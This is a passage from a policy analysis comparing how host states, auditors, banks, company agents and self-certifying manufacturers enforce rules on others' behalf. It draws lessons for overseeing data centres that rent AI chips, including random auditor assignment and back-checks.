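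Critics point to how long cases take. In 2018, European consumer groups complained that Google manipulated people into letting it track their location. The Irish regulator opened its inquiry on 4 February 2020 and announced a €403 million fine on 21 September 2026. It found that Google had processed location data unlawfully between 2018 and 2020. Rudl (2026), in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch* ("Only a €400 million fine for Google's years of lawbreaking"), calls Ireland a bottleneck and describes nearly a decade of complaints that its regulator drags out cases, favours large technology companies and makes secret arrangements with them. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer federation BEUC, welcomed the decision but said that acting late can do as much harm as not acting.

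The companies have also paid less than half a percent of their fines so far. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, and barely €20 million has reached the state. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies appeal the large ones. A company deciding in 2020 whether to change its tracking would have had little reason to fear having to pay a fine before 2027.

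Defenders of Ireland's record can point first to the size of its fines. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines* reports that Ireland has issued eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and that its total is almost four times second-placed France's. In 2025 the Irish regulator concluded four large inquiries and imposed €530.8 million in fines, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*. Nearly all of that was one penalty against TikTok for transferring Europeans' data to China, which the regulator also ordered it to suspend. National regulators together imposed €1.15 billion that year, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, so Ireland's share was 46%. Sweden's total was €23,350, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*.

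The Irish data protection regulator's draft decisions are a better test of its willingness to enforce than the size of its fines, which would be expected to be the largest because Ireland has the largest companies. Under the GDPR, other countries' regulators can object to a lead regulator's draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, can overrule it. In 2021 the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. The board made it reconsider, and the fine became €225 million. In 2023 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, and the board told it to impose one. That fine was €1.2 billion, the largest ever under the GDPR. In these two cases alone, other regulators added nearly €1.4 billion, about a third of the €4.04 billion that Ireland had imposed by the end of 2025.

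The delays might be due to a shortage of staff or to legal challenges from the companies, which the regulator's 2025 report says have increased in its cross-border inquiries. A shortage of staff doesn't explain why the regulator proposed such low fines, because a fine of €50 million takes as much work to justify as one of €225 million. The regulator could still have had honest legal reasons. In the Meta case, it argued that an order to stop the transfers was enough and that a fine would be disproportionate. Paying a lot of Irish tax also doesn't make a company immune, since the regulator has fined LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, €310 million.

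France provides a rough comparison. In January 2019 its regulator fined Google €50 million under the GDPR, less than eight months after receiving the complaints. It could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about users' data. The French case was narrower than the one over location tracking, but that hardly explains a six-year difference.

The evidence is consistent with Ireland having a cautious regulator and not wanting to frighten its largest taxpayers, though nobody has shown that those taxpayers influenced a decision. The difference between caution and capture hardly matters to someone in Germany whose location Google tracked in 2018. The arrangement worked as well as it did partly because regulators in other countries could read Ireland's draft decisions and change them.

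EU lawmakers made enforcement more central in later laws, partly to avoid repeating this experience. The Digital Services Act of 2022 gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act also gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has been somewhat faster, taking about two years to fine the social network X €120 million in December 2025.

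Central enforcers also face pressure. The European Commission has a trade relationship with Washington to protect, even though it does not depend on Google's taxes. When it fined Google €890 million in July 2026 for breaking other EU digital rules, The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats* (2026) treated the decision as a test of the American president's threats to protect the industry.

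Centralising enforcement suits online platforms and AI models because much of the evidence is documents, data and code, which a company can send to Brussels. It would help less with a rule on who uses which chips, since somebody has to inspect the data centre in person. The EU's solution is therefore more promising for safety rules than for security rules.

### Ships and their flags

A shipowner who dislikes one country's standards can register the ship in another with some paperwork, which is easier than moving a technology company out of Ireland. Every merchant ship has a *flag state*, the country that registers it and is responsible under international law for its safety wherever it sails. The owner often has no other connection with that country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage and earn fees for it.

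Flag states are poor local enforcers because their ships may never visit them. Officials in the ports where ships call have physical access to them. Since 1982, a group of European countries, later joined by Canada, has coordinated port inspections under the Paris Memorandum. Inspectors board foreign ships and detain those that are unfit to sail. They detained about 4% of the ships they inspected in 2023 and 2024. The rate for the best flags, such as Denmark's, is usually 1% or 2%.

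The group publishes a ranking based on three years of detentions, with 7% as the benchmark. For a flag with *N* inspections, it calculates two limits:

black list: more than 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93) detentions

white list: fewer than 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93) detentions

The square root allows for luck, so a few unlucky ships don't put a small register on the black list. With 1,000 inspections, a flag goes on the black list if it has 84 or more detentions, the white list if it has 56 or fewer, and the grey list if it falls in between. The group then grades the flags on the black list by repeating the test with higher benchmarks, and the worst grade is for detention rates clearly above about 16%. Cameroon has been near the bottom of recent lists.

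Owners care about the ranking because inspectors use it to decide which ships to visit. A low-risk ship can go two or three years without a routine inspection, while a high-risk ship faces one every five or six months. A ship with a blacklisted flag can lose access to the region's ports after its third detention in three years. Time in port costs owners money, so a flag with a bad record is expensive even if its fees are low.

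This gives registers a commercial reason to be strict. Liberia and the Marshall Islands depend on foreign owners who could leave at any time, and both have been on the white list for years. Competition between hosts therefore need not lower standards, as long as somebody else inspects the results and penalises the customers of lax hosts.

Port inspections also seem to improve ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff studied about 4,000 inspections by the Swedish authorities between 1996 and 2001, and estimated in 2008 that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at the next one by 63%. The study counted faults rather than accidents, and it was not an experiment. Some owners would have repaired their ships anyway, and a ship inspected at its worst will tend to have fewer faults next time.

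The system has little effect on owners who can avoid the ports. Since Western countries imposed sanctions on Russian oil, many old tankers have moved between small registers such as Gabon's, and some have sailed under flags whose registers turned out to be fake. They deliver their cargoes to ports that check ships less strictly. A Chinese AI developer that can get enough computing power from Chinese chips would be in a similar position.

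### Which conditions hold for data centres?

A data centre's host state has the physical access of a port and the financial interest of a flag state.

| Enforcer | Who suffers most if it fails | How a company can leave | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's pollution board | People in Gujarat | With difficulty, because the plant is fixed | Indian courts and national authorities |
| Ireland's data regulator | Mostly people in other EU countries | By moving its European headquarters | Regulators in other EU countries, by vote |
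| A flag state | Crews, and people on coasts where ships run aground | By re-registering the ship | Port inspectors |
| A data centre's host state | Often people in other countries | Customers can leave, but the building can't | Nobody with a right to enter |

**Investment at stake.** A company that has built a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, cannot move it, so the host state has more power over the company after construction than before. Ireland had less power over its largest taxpayers, which could shift profits without moving much equipment. But companies build data centres in stages, and a government that wants the next stage has a reason to be lenient about the present one. Malaysia is in this position now, with projects that depend on Chinese demand. A host that has finished expanding, perhaps because it has no spare electricity, might enforce the rules more strictly than one still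 looking for investors.

An operator also depends more on each large customer than a state does. Losing one may matter little to a national economy but could bankrupt an operator with debts to repay. So *r* probably falls faster with customer size for operators, and a state with a varied economy could enforce rules even when its own companies would rather ignore them.

**Rival hosts.** Because the American rule on remote access applies wherever the chip is, a covered customer that moves from Malaysia to Indonesia gains something only if the new host checks less carefully. Hosts can therefore compete for customers by being lax, as some shipping registers do. Port inspections can catch ships from lax registers, but chips don't regularly return to the United States to be inspected. The nearest equivalent is BIS's chance to review an operator's record, and its host's, when the operator wants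 to buy more chips.

**The host may have few trained staff.** The host in the worked example saw 90% of sites, which is realistic for a country with as few sites as Malaysia. The assumption that it would find 80% of the violations at those sites is much less safe. Trade officials can read a customs declaration, but few have traced a cloud customer through three subsidiaries or compared a power log with a bill. If the host found only 20% of violations at the sites it saw, it would find 18% of the total, and *r* would have to exceed 44% for it to beat the distant regulator. The distant regulator would need inspectors with the same skills, but far fewer of them.

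Lack of skill also makes capture harder to detect. When a host reports no violations, Washington cannot tell whether it is hiding them or does not know how to find them. Training the host's officials would help them find violations, and if they still reported none, Washington could be more confident that ignorance was not the reason.

**State-owned operators.** In Tirole's model, the supervisor and agent have separate interests, so they need a secret payment to collude. When a government owns the operator, as Saudi Arabia does with Humain, no payment is necessary, because the supervisor already shares in the profits. Such a host would still be of some use, because it might report violations by its company's competitors very thoroughly. But the rule-maker would then have accurate information about part of the market and a false impression of the rest.

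A host's willingness to enforce a rule depends partly on who suffers if enforcement fails. Export controls mainly protect the country that writes them, so the host pays for enforcement while others get most of the benefit. Some safety rules also protect the host. If a customer's model began breaking into computers, the host's own banks and hospitals might be among the victims, and its government would want to know quickly. A host that discloses little about who rents its chips might therefore still report that kind of emergency.

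## How reliably do private companies check others on a regulator's behalf?

A data centre operator answers to owners and lenders rather than voters, so it has less reason than a government to care whom a careless check might hurt. Lawmakers often try to change that by making such companies liable. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should do this to people who neither commit misconduct nor gain most from it, but could prevent it. Examples include accountants whose clients commit fraud and employers who hire people with no right to work. A *gatekeeper* stops wrongdoing by withholding something the wrongdoer needs, such as an auditor's signature or, in a data centre, the use of chips. Kraakman's theory supports liability for gatekeepers when:

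- penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter enough of them;
- gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to act;
- gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whoever else it could turn to;
- the law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

There is a case for making data centre operators liable, because American courts can do little to a company in Shanghai and an operator loses rent by refusing it as a customer. It is less clear that operators would stop a customer's misconduct, since a customer refused by one operator can try another. Rules about who the customer is cost less than rules about what it is building.

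Reputation does not always keep a gatekeeper honest, so liability may still be needed. An auditor with thousands of clients gains little by helping one of them cheat, and loses a lot if investors stop trusting its audits. Yet Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and did not survive the scandal. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, but they mattered much more to the partner who ran the Enron account, and he made many of the decisions. Some data centre operators rely on only a few clients. CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company, got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft.

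### Checkers paid by the companies they check

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution on three visits a year and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. The court that set up the system included safeguards, such as requiring auditors to renew their certification every two years and barring them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

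In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement alongside their experiment on inspections. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to use private auditors. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. Under this system, they chose each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits called *back-checks*. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

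Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also back-checked some plants under the ordinary system, without telling the auditors. The table uses the researchers' estimates for all pollutants. Its last row is approximate because it treats every difference between the auditors' results and the back-checks as a hidden violation.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
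| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors hid almost two-thirds of the violations. They also seem to have invented numbers that would not attract attention. For soot and dust, they reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. The reform cut false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. Plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

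In the worked example of a host that might hide violations, the host did better than a distant regulator if it reported more than 11% of the violations it found. Even Gujarat's unreformed auditors reported a larger share than that. However, the experiment doesn't show whether they reported their largest clients less often, which was the main danger in the example.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not isolate the effect of each one. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and the results provide little evidence about those plants. The regulator was also fairly tough. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. More honest audits might have less effect where companies do not expect punishment.

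The blogger gulzar05 (2015) calls the ordinary system a "disingenuous" baseline, arguing that auditors chosen and paid by the plants were bound to do badly and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. This is a fair objection to treating the 80% improvement as typical of audit reform. But having plants choose and pay their auditors makes the experiment more relevant to data centres, where the customer also chooses and pays the company that is supposed to check it. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

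Evidence from other industries points the same way. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers to foreign buyers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid instead of the buyer, when members of the team had visited before, and when the team had less experience or training. According to Human Rights Watch, the audits date from 2004 to 2006 and cover 66 countries. Its own interviews with auditors include accounts of requests to delete findings or report serious ones only by word of mouth. The auditors in the study were not assigned at random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have had better factories, and factories may have improved between visits. But the results agree with those from Gujarat, where auditors were assigned at random, so leniency is the more likely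 explanation.

Competition can make a paid checker more lenient too. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found in 2013 that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Drivers often switched garages after their cars failed. Data centre operators that compete for the same customers might also check them less carefully, even though having many operators could make a rule-maker less dependent on any one of them.

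### Companies that vet their own customers

Checking is an auditor's job, but for a data centre operator it is an extra cost of selling something else, as it is for the agents who set up companies. Many of these agents sell *shell companies*, which have no business of their own but can hold bank accounts and property. Most buyers have lawful reasons, but criminals use shell companies to hide who owns their money. Under the standard set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, authorities must be able to find the real owner. In practice, this means that the agent has to check the buyer's identity.

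In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents who set up companies ask customers for proper identification. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and what identity documents the agent needed. In 48% of replies, agents did not ask for proper identification, meaning certified copies of a photo document, and in 22% they asked for no documents at all.

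Counting the many that got no answer, 8.4% of enquiries in the international sample led to an offer of an untraceable company. A buyer who wrote to 35 such agents would have had about a 95% chance of at least one offer. Renting a large cluster is harder, because far fewer companies have one to rent. But if 20 operators had the capacity and each had a 5% chance of failing to spot a disguised customer, the customer would still have a 64% chance of getting past at least one, assuming their mistakes were independent.

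The researchers varied the emails at random to see what influenced the agents. In the international sample, 18.9% of agents asked an ordinary customer from a low-risk country for certified documents. Mentioning the international rule or the risk of penalties did not increase that share, and offering to pay extra for confidentiality reduced it to 14.2%. However, agents were not more willing to drop every check for extra money, as the share offering to require no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%. Agents were more careful with customers whose profile suggested terrorist financing, but many replied less often to obviously risky customers without checking them more strictly when they did reply.

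Agents in tax havens did best. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) later estimated that a buyer would have had to approach more than 25 of them to get an untraceable company, compared with about ten in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the original study's separate American sample, 41.5% of agents who replied asked for no documents. Rich countries had pressed tax havens hard to tighten their rules but neglected their own agents, whom many did not license. Several countries that did license and inspect agents had near-perfect records. This is among the best evidence that companies can vet their paying customers reliably if a government supervises them.

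Rules alone seem to have had less effect. Findley and colleagues compared agents' behaviour with the strictness of each country's laws in 2010, and the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. After a decade of further reform, a second round of enquiries in 2020 and 2021 found that offers that required no documents had risen from 8.7% to 10% of enquiries, full compliance had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%, and outright refusals had risen from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers contacted a different pool of agents the second time, so these small changes may mean nothing, but there is no sign of improvement. Both rounds measured what agents offered by email, and some agents might have asked for documents before completing a sale.

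Banks, whose checks Egan and Heim wanted to adapt for data centre operators, must also watch customers' transactions and report suspicious ones. They face closer supervision and larger fines than company agents. Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe a further experiment in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), which tested how banks and intermediaries responded to requests for anonymous access to the financial system. The researchers concluded that banks, like company agents, paid remarkably little attention to how risky a customer looked. The FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate", because banks so often treated them as boxes to tick.

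American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million *suspicious activity reports* in the 2023 fiscal year. In a survey of 19 large banks that an industry group published in 2018, a median of about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure may understate the reports' value, because banks have an interest in showing that the work is wasteful and investigators can use a report without telling the bank. Still, the figures fit the economist Előd Takáts's 2011 argument that larger fines can make reporting less useful. If a bank faces a heavy fine for missing a criminal and no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, it will report almost everyone, and the authorities will learn little from any one report. In the monitoring example with 99 correct alarms and 306 false ones, an operator in this position would send the regulator all 405.

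A bank can also protect itself by dropping a whole category of customers, which regulators call *de-risking*. In 2013 the British bank Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which carried a large share of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. Some of the firms' customers had to find less visible ways to send money, and the closures did not make those customers any safer. The chip trade shows signs of the same thing. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, though the American rule does not require them to go that far.

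Banks have missed very large crimes despite heavy regulation. TD Bank, a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said that for more than six years its American business had not automatically monitored 92% of its transactions by value. One group of criminals moved over $470 million through the bank after giving its employees about $57,000 in gift cards. As with Arthur Andersen, a few employees had very different incentives from the company, which bore the consequences of their actions.

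Companies that make synthetic DNA to order also vet their customers and check what they order. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish Flu killed 50 million people* (2024) describes a test in which 36 of 38 companies shipped material that should have raised questions, and only one detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium promise to screen orders, but they shipped about as often as other companies (12 of 13 members and 24 of 25 non-members). The consortium tested members' screening when they joined but did not require later tests, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

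One test of 38 companies cannot establish how they generally treat suspicious orders, and most were screening voluntarily at their own expense. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that experts estimate companies fill about 20% of orders without any screening. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers. Gammack's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* says that providers themselves are asking for enforceable rules. This makes commercial sense, because a company that screens carefully on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't.

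### Companies that certify themselves

An AI developer with its own data centre would be checking itself, and American aviation has relied on a similar arrangement for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to approve work on its behalf. Boeing pays and manages these employees.

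In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both accidents partly to MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, a 2021 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing had followed the established process. However, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing did not give the employees who acted for the FAA enough independence. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, Boeing's engineers had done most of the work to show that the aircraft met the rules, and did not tell the FAA about critical details.

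In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that congressional investigators later disclosed, 39% of these employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure from management. The FAA also lacked the expertise and staff to supervise them properly, as airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms* notes. A regulator that delegates because it has too few experts may also lack the expertise to notice when delegation fails.

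The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and expected to implement them by 2025, but two were still open in June 2026. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier (Department of Transportation OIG, 2024). The inspector general's audit of Boeing's production found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve problems there (summarised in Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*).

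These findings show how delegation failed at Boeing, but not how often it fails in general. Manufacturers' employees have approved a great deal of safe work, and the inspector general describes the FAA's historical safety record as excellent. Aviation also has a way to discover and correct mistakes that AI mostly lacks, because crashes are public and investigators can usually establish their cause. If a developer skipped a safety test in its own data centre, there might be no accident to reveal it, or the accident might happen years later on someone else's computers.

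### Evidence from cloud and chip companies

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often cloud companies identify customers correctly or turn away those they should refuse. *Global Shell Games* shows that researchers could run such a test fairly cheaply. Existing outside tests cover other qualities. SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* reports on security tests of companies that rent out AI chips, which are part of a rating system that also covers performance and reliability. An operator could score well on all three and still rent to a front company.

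*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of the computing power each customer has received. Providers would compile the figures from their own billing and usage records and submit them twice a year. This would reveal a lot about honest providers, but a provider that wanted to hide a customer could leave it out of the figures.

Enforcement cases provide some evidence about exporters. BIS says it imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Kharon reports that Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, and its South Korean subsidiary settled for another $252 million in February 2026. These totals mostly reflect a few large cases and how hard BIS was looking, so the rise in penalties doesn't measure how much more often exporters broke the rules.

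The most instructive case for operators is Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, which settled with the US government in July 2025 for about $140 million. Some of its employees in China had redirected sales to a blacklisted customer through front companies. Mondaq's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* concludes that a customer's signed assurances do not protect a seller who ignores warning signs. The case also shows that a local office that profits from a sale may tell headquarters little about it. An American cloud company with a sales team in Singapore or Johor could have the same problem.

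According to Alvarez & Marsal (2026), one indictment alleges that senior leaders, not rogue employees, organised a scheme to get controlled technology to China. Other cases involve dedicated smugglers. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes Operation Gatekeeper, in which US authorities disrupted a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. These cases do not show how often ordinary sellers check properly, because investigators choose cases on suspicion rather than at random.

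Press reports suggest that ownership is easy to miss, or to ignore. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reports that one of these customers is among Nvidia's "preferred partners" and the other changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. Nvidia may have known about the Chinese ownership and broken no rule, since exports are controlled more strictly than sales inside the United States. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) describes how a journalist used corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. A supplier could have looked up the same kind of records.

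Nvidia's own policy was looser before the American rule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 7 November that the company wanted foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, so a provider could still get 49% from Chinese customers. The reports that sellers would accept no Chinese customers came less than three weeks later. Sellers could change quickly because refusing a whole nationality requires less investigation than judging each customer, although they still have to find out who is Chinese.

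### The closest comparisons

The table ranks the comparisons by how closely each checker's work resembles that of an operator renting chips to outside customers.

| Checker | What it has in common with an operator | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Banks | Long relationships with large customers; they can identify, monitor, report and cut off | Regulators have supervised them for decades |
| 2. Company-formation agents | They must find the person behind a company, often in another country | A typical sale is small and quickly over |
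| 3. DNA synthesis companies | They vet customers for dangers that would mostly harm other people | They can read the order, while an operator normally can't read the code |
| 4. Pollution and factory auditors | The company under inspection often chooses and pays them | Checking is their whole business |
| 5. Boeing | An operator that develops its own models would also certify itself | Boeing has no outside customer to vet |

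The quality of the evidence follows roughly the opposite order. Gujarat has a randomised trial with independent measurements to check the reports against, while nobody knows what share of money laundering banks miss. The sizes of the effects are therefore a poor guide to AI oversight. Their direction is a better guide, because in several industries and countries checkers were more lenient towards those who paid them. A neocloud that depends on a few tenants probably has a stronger incentive to be lenient than a bank with a million customers.

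When a company runs its own models in its own data centre, Boeing becomes the most relevant case. Even this comparison may be too favourable to the company, since Boeing's authorised employees at least had a legal duty to the FAA.

### Operators with a stake in the customer

Many of the largest operators fall between these cases, because they own part of the AI developers that rent from them. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By then, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and was its main cloud provider. Google had also invested in Anthropic and rented chips to it, while developing competing models itself.

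A cloud company's stake in an AI developer can be worth far more than the yearly profit from renting it chips. In the worked example, a customer with 50,000 chips brought its operator about $394 million in profit a year. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in October 2025, which put Microsoft's share at $135 billion. If reporting a serious violation reduced OpenAI's value by just 1%, Microsoft would lose $1.35 billion on paper, more than three times that yearly profit. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Short and Toffel) reviews earlier studies and finds that monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with a company or a chance to sell it other services. A cloud company that has invested in a developer usually has both of these reasons to be lenient, in addition to its shares.

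Investors also have reasons to check carefully. A disaster would cost Microsoft much more than 1% of its stake, and an investor can ask for information that an operator that only rents out computing power would never see. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, could give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information, and some rights of consultation and control. An operator that has invested in a developer may therefore be unusually good at discovering a problem but also unusually reluctant to report it. It might press the developer to fix the problem privately, which would protect the public if it worked but would leave the regulator uninformed.

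This conflict of interest matters more for rules that would have operators report large training runs or stop a dangerous model than for the American rule on remote access. Those rules would cover developers that the operators partly own. Under the remote access rule, Microsoft has no obvious interest in helping a Chinese competitor of OpenAI, apart from the income from renting out computing power.

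An operator can also be too eager to report. Google competes with some of the developers that rent its chips, so it could gain customers if a false alarm interrupted a rival's training run. A rival renting chips from Google would reasonably object to giving it more information than the bill requires, even if the rival had nothing to hide from the regulator.

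## How can a rule-maker check that the host is doing its job?

A clean report from a host may mean that there were no violations, or that the host missed or hid some. To tell which, a rule-maker needs some evidence from a source other than the host.

### Twenty visits

The simplest way to get that evidence is to back-check a sample of sites, as engineers did in Gujarat. Suppose a host state oversees 200 data centres and reports that all of them comply, when ten of them (5%) are in breach. The rule-maker picks 20 sites at random and sends its own inspectors. They miss all ten offenders only if every one is among the 180 sites that nobody visits. The chance of that is:

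(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

The inspectors therefore have about a two-in-three chance of visiting at least one offender. If they recognise only 80% of the breaches at the sites they visit, their chance of finding one falls to 57%. Even inspectors who recognised every breach would need 51 visits for a 95% chance of finding one.

One discovery is enough to show that the host's report was wrong, but 20 visits reach, on average, only one of the ten sites in breach. An operator with a 10% chance of a visit would lose on average by cheating only if the penalty were more than ten times its gain. If all 20 visits find nothing, the rule-maker can be 95% confident only that fewer than 27 sites are in breach. But if the same ten sites stayed in breach and the rule-maker drew a new sample every year, it would have a 96% chance of visiting at least one of them within three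 years.

These figures assume that nobody can predict the draw. Extra visits to the largest or most suspicious sites would catch more violators, but the rule-maker should leave those visits out when it estimates how reliable the host is.

### Who picks and pays the auditor?

A rule-maker can also change the first inspector's incentives. In Gujarat, random assignment, payment from a central fund and back-checks together cut false reports by about 80%. A data centre audit could use all three.

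The rule-maker would keep a list of accredited firms and randomly assign one to each site every year. It should run the draw itself, because a captured ministry could steer a lenient firm towards a state-owned operator. The rule-maker has no authority to impose random assignment on a foreign company, but it can make accepting the assigned firm a condition of buying chips.

Operators would pay a levy into a common fund, which would pay every auditor the same fee. At an invented price of $100,000 per audit, 200 audits would cost $20 million a year, and repeating 20 of them would add $2 million. If the sites held a million chips in total, the levy would be $22 per chip per year, less than 0.1% of the $26,280 a chip earns annually at the earlier illustrative price.

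Back-checks would be harder than in Gujarat, because a data centre can change its customers within hours. The auditor would have to leave a dated record that others could check, including the serial numbers it saw, the ownership documents it relied on and the meter readings it took. A second team could then look for the same chips and trace the same customers. The fund could pay a bonus to auditors whose findings the second team confirmed.

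American rules already include some safeguards of this kind. The January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) bars the testing laboratory from having a financial interest in any party to the sale and lets it choose its own sample of chips. But the exporter seems to arrange the test, so a laboratory that often failed chips might lose business. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board re-examines a selection of company audits, funded by a levy mostly on listed companies. In 39% of the audits reviewed in its 2024 inspections, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The board chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, companies choose and pay these auditors, and the board's reviews have not removed the problem.

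Operators would object to letting in an auditor they don't know who might also work for a competitor. The rule-maker could require auditors to have security clearances and let an operator reject one name per draw if it gave a reason. If operators could reject more names, or reject them without a reason, they would use that right to choose their auditors again.

### Auditing the national authority

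When the host is a government, the rule-maker can examine how well its ministry inspects. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation authorities this way since 1999. A government first answers several hundred questions about its system, such as whether it has enough qualified inspectors. ICAO's auditors then visit, read the files and score the answers, and the government has to submit a plan to fix any problems they found. If an authority is letting airlines fly without meeting minimum standards, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern".

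An ICAO audit changed what officials and airlines did in Thailand, but this took almost three years, and pressure from countries that refused new Thai flights probably contributed a lot. In January 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how the Thai authority certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and ICAO published its concern in June. Thailand set up a new regulator, began recertifying its airlines, and in September 2017 stopped about a dozen of them from flying abroad until they had passed. ICAO lifted the concern the next month.

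The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose rules on identifying customers apply to banks and company-formation agents, checks governments through peer review. Officials from several other countries read a government's laws, spend two or three weeks interviewing people there, and grade its laws separately from its results. Countries with serious weaknesses can be put on the *grey list* and monitored more closely until they complete an agreed plan. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the list.

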